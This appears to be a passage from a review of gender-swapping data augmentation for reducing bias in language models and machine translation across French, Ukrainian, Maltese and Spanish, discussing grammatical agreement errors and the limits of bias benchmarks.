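After training on data that included the rewritten text, the French system also made a new mistake, often translating "she" as "il" (he). It translated the example about the driver as "La coiffeuse a crié à la conductrice parce qu'il a percuté la voiture." The driver is correctly female, but the pronoun is masculine. WinoMT still counts this translation as correct because it checks only the driver's gender.

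Naik and colleagues found likely causes in the rewritten text. Sometimes the program failed to change a pronoun, as in the sentence about the client and the photograph. At other times the English pronoun and the noun referred to different people. "He didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling" became "She didn't wait around…" in English. In French, the program made the reporter female but correctly left "il" unchanged, because "il" didn't refer to the reporter. The new sentence pair therefore matched "she" with "il".

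The original sentences contained about three times as many uses of "he" as "she", so the program paired "she" with "il" much more often than "he" with "elle". Spanish and Italian often leave out subject pronouns, which may be why the systems for those languages didn't learn the mistake.

The French system had originally learned from 134.7 million sentence pairs, yet it picked up a new error from further training on data that included only about a thousand pairs of original and rewritten text, some of them faulty. This is strong evidence that a small number of errors can do harm. The study included no system trained on naive swaps, so we can't tell from it how much worse those would have been.

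More recent work also tries to give translation systems grammatical information. Garcia Estrada, Mash and colleagues (2026) report in *Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* that structured linguistic knowledge can make translations fairer and references to people more consistent, the kind of consistency that the French system lost.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

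Ukrainian marks gender on nouns, adjectives and past-tense verbs, so "the doctor on duty reported" is *cherhovyi likar poinformuvav* for a man and *cherhova likarka poinformuvala* for a woman. Nahurna and Romanyshyn (2025), in *Gender Swapping as a Data Augmentation Technique*, rewrote 1,513 Ukrainian sentences containing job titles, 83% of which were masculine and 3.8% feminine.

GPT-4o-mini was prompted to reverse the gender in each sentence, and 16 native speakers checked the results. The reviewers accepted 58.5% of the sentences, corrected 37.6% and rejected 3.9% as too difficult or ambiguous. The errors included wrong agreement, feminine job titles that don't exist, and unnecessary changes to names and other nouns.

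The researchers then trained a model to find names, job titles and other items in text. Adding the corrected sentences to the training data raised the share of feminine job titles it found from 69% to 80%, but lowered the share of masculine ones from 64% to 59%. On the original test sentences, where most titles were masculine, its F1 score for job titles fell from 69.6 to 66.1.

The original model was already slightly better at finding feminine titles, so the new text widened that gap from 5 to 21 percentage points. This is useful for finding more women in Ukrainian text, but it doesn't show that the model became less stereotyped. The study also didn't test how much the human corrections contributed.

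For French, *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) describes HEIMAT, a method that fills sentence templates with text from a large language model instead of words from a fixed list. The researchers adapted the templates so that articles and adjectives would agree. The overall CrowS-Pairs scores of two French models, CamemBERT and FrALBERT, moved closer to 50. This supports using generated text in French, but the overall scores don't show how much of the change concerns gender.

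Swapped English text can also affect a model's behaviour in a language with gender agreement. Zhou and Lu trained the multilingual model XLM-R on English Wikipedia text with swapped terms for gender, race and religion. Its bias score fell by 12.7% in English and 6.3% in Russian. But training on English text with dropout but no swapping lowered the Russian score by 5.0%, so swapping may account for little of the improvement. The scores combine gender bias with bias about race, nationality and religion.

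Further training on any text can change a bias score, so a control is essential. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* criticises earlier studies for comparing a debiased model only with the version before the further training. Its own tests trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on text with stereotypes filtered out and grammar-aware swaps made. The resulting models did not consistently do better on bias tests, which suggests that grammatically correct text alone doesn't guarantee a less biased model.

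*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a small-scale English experiment in which a language model rewrote training text by randomly changing references to gender and race. Training on the rewritten text reduced bias more than list-based swapping did, and slightly improved the trained model's general performance. The researchers suggest that the rewritten text was more varied and covered more groups, and that rewriting may have repaired awkward word order. None of these advantages involves gender agreement, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of what to expect in Spanish or Maltese.

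### Whether lost agreement matters if bias falls

Some developers may reasonably accept bad grammar. In Maltese, a quarter of the altered sentences checked contained errors, yet BERTu's bias scores fell. Models like BERTu often classify or label text instead of writing it, so a wrong verb ending might never reach a reader. A language with few speakers may also lack the software and money needed for a good rewriter.

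These bias scores can't show whether the model still handles grammar correctly. CrowS-Pairs scores only the words that two sentences share, and gender agreement changes the others. In the Spanish pair "Ella es una ingeniera mala" and "Él es un ingeniero malo" (she or he is a bad engineer), the only complete word shared is "es". The test never scores the model's predictions of the article or adjective, so it can't detect whether the model has started to prefer the ungrammatical "un ingeniera".

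Neither SEAT nor Sun's method can detect damaged grammar. SEAT doesn't compare correct and incorrect agreement, and Sun's method removes agreement from the test by design, which makes it a fairer measure of bias. The 2019 comparison found the damage in Spanish only because it measured grammaticality separately, using a log ratio.

A low bias score can result from poor knowledge of the language. Zhou and Lu measured a bias score of 26.4 for Qwen 2.5 in Chinese, which it handles well, and 13.0 in Thai, which it doesn't properly support. They attribute the low Thai score to the model's failure to understand the text, not to fairness. Similarly, if swapped text weakened a model's knowledge of which words go with "he" and "she", its preferences between paired sentences could weaken too. Its CrowS-Pairs score might then move towards 50 without the model becoming fairer.

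There is no evidence that this happened in Maltese. Only about 4% of the training sentences were faulty, and BERTu had already learned from a large amount of correct text. But the French translation system shows that a model can still learn a repeated error despite its existing knowledge, and that a bias test can count the faulty result as correct.

Galea and Borg have published their code and data, so other researchers could check the Maltese models directly. They could compare the probabilities the models assign to "Hi taħdem" (she works) and to the incorrect "Hi jaħdem" before training, after training on the original text, and after training on the swapped text.
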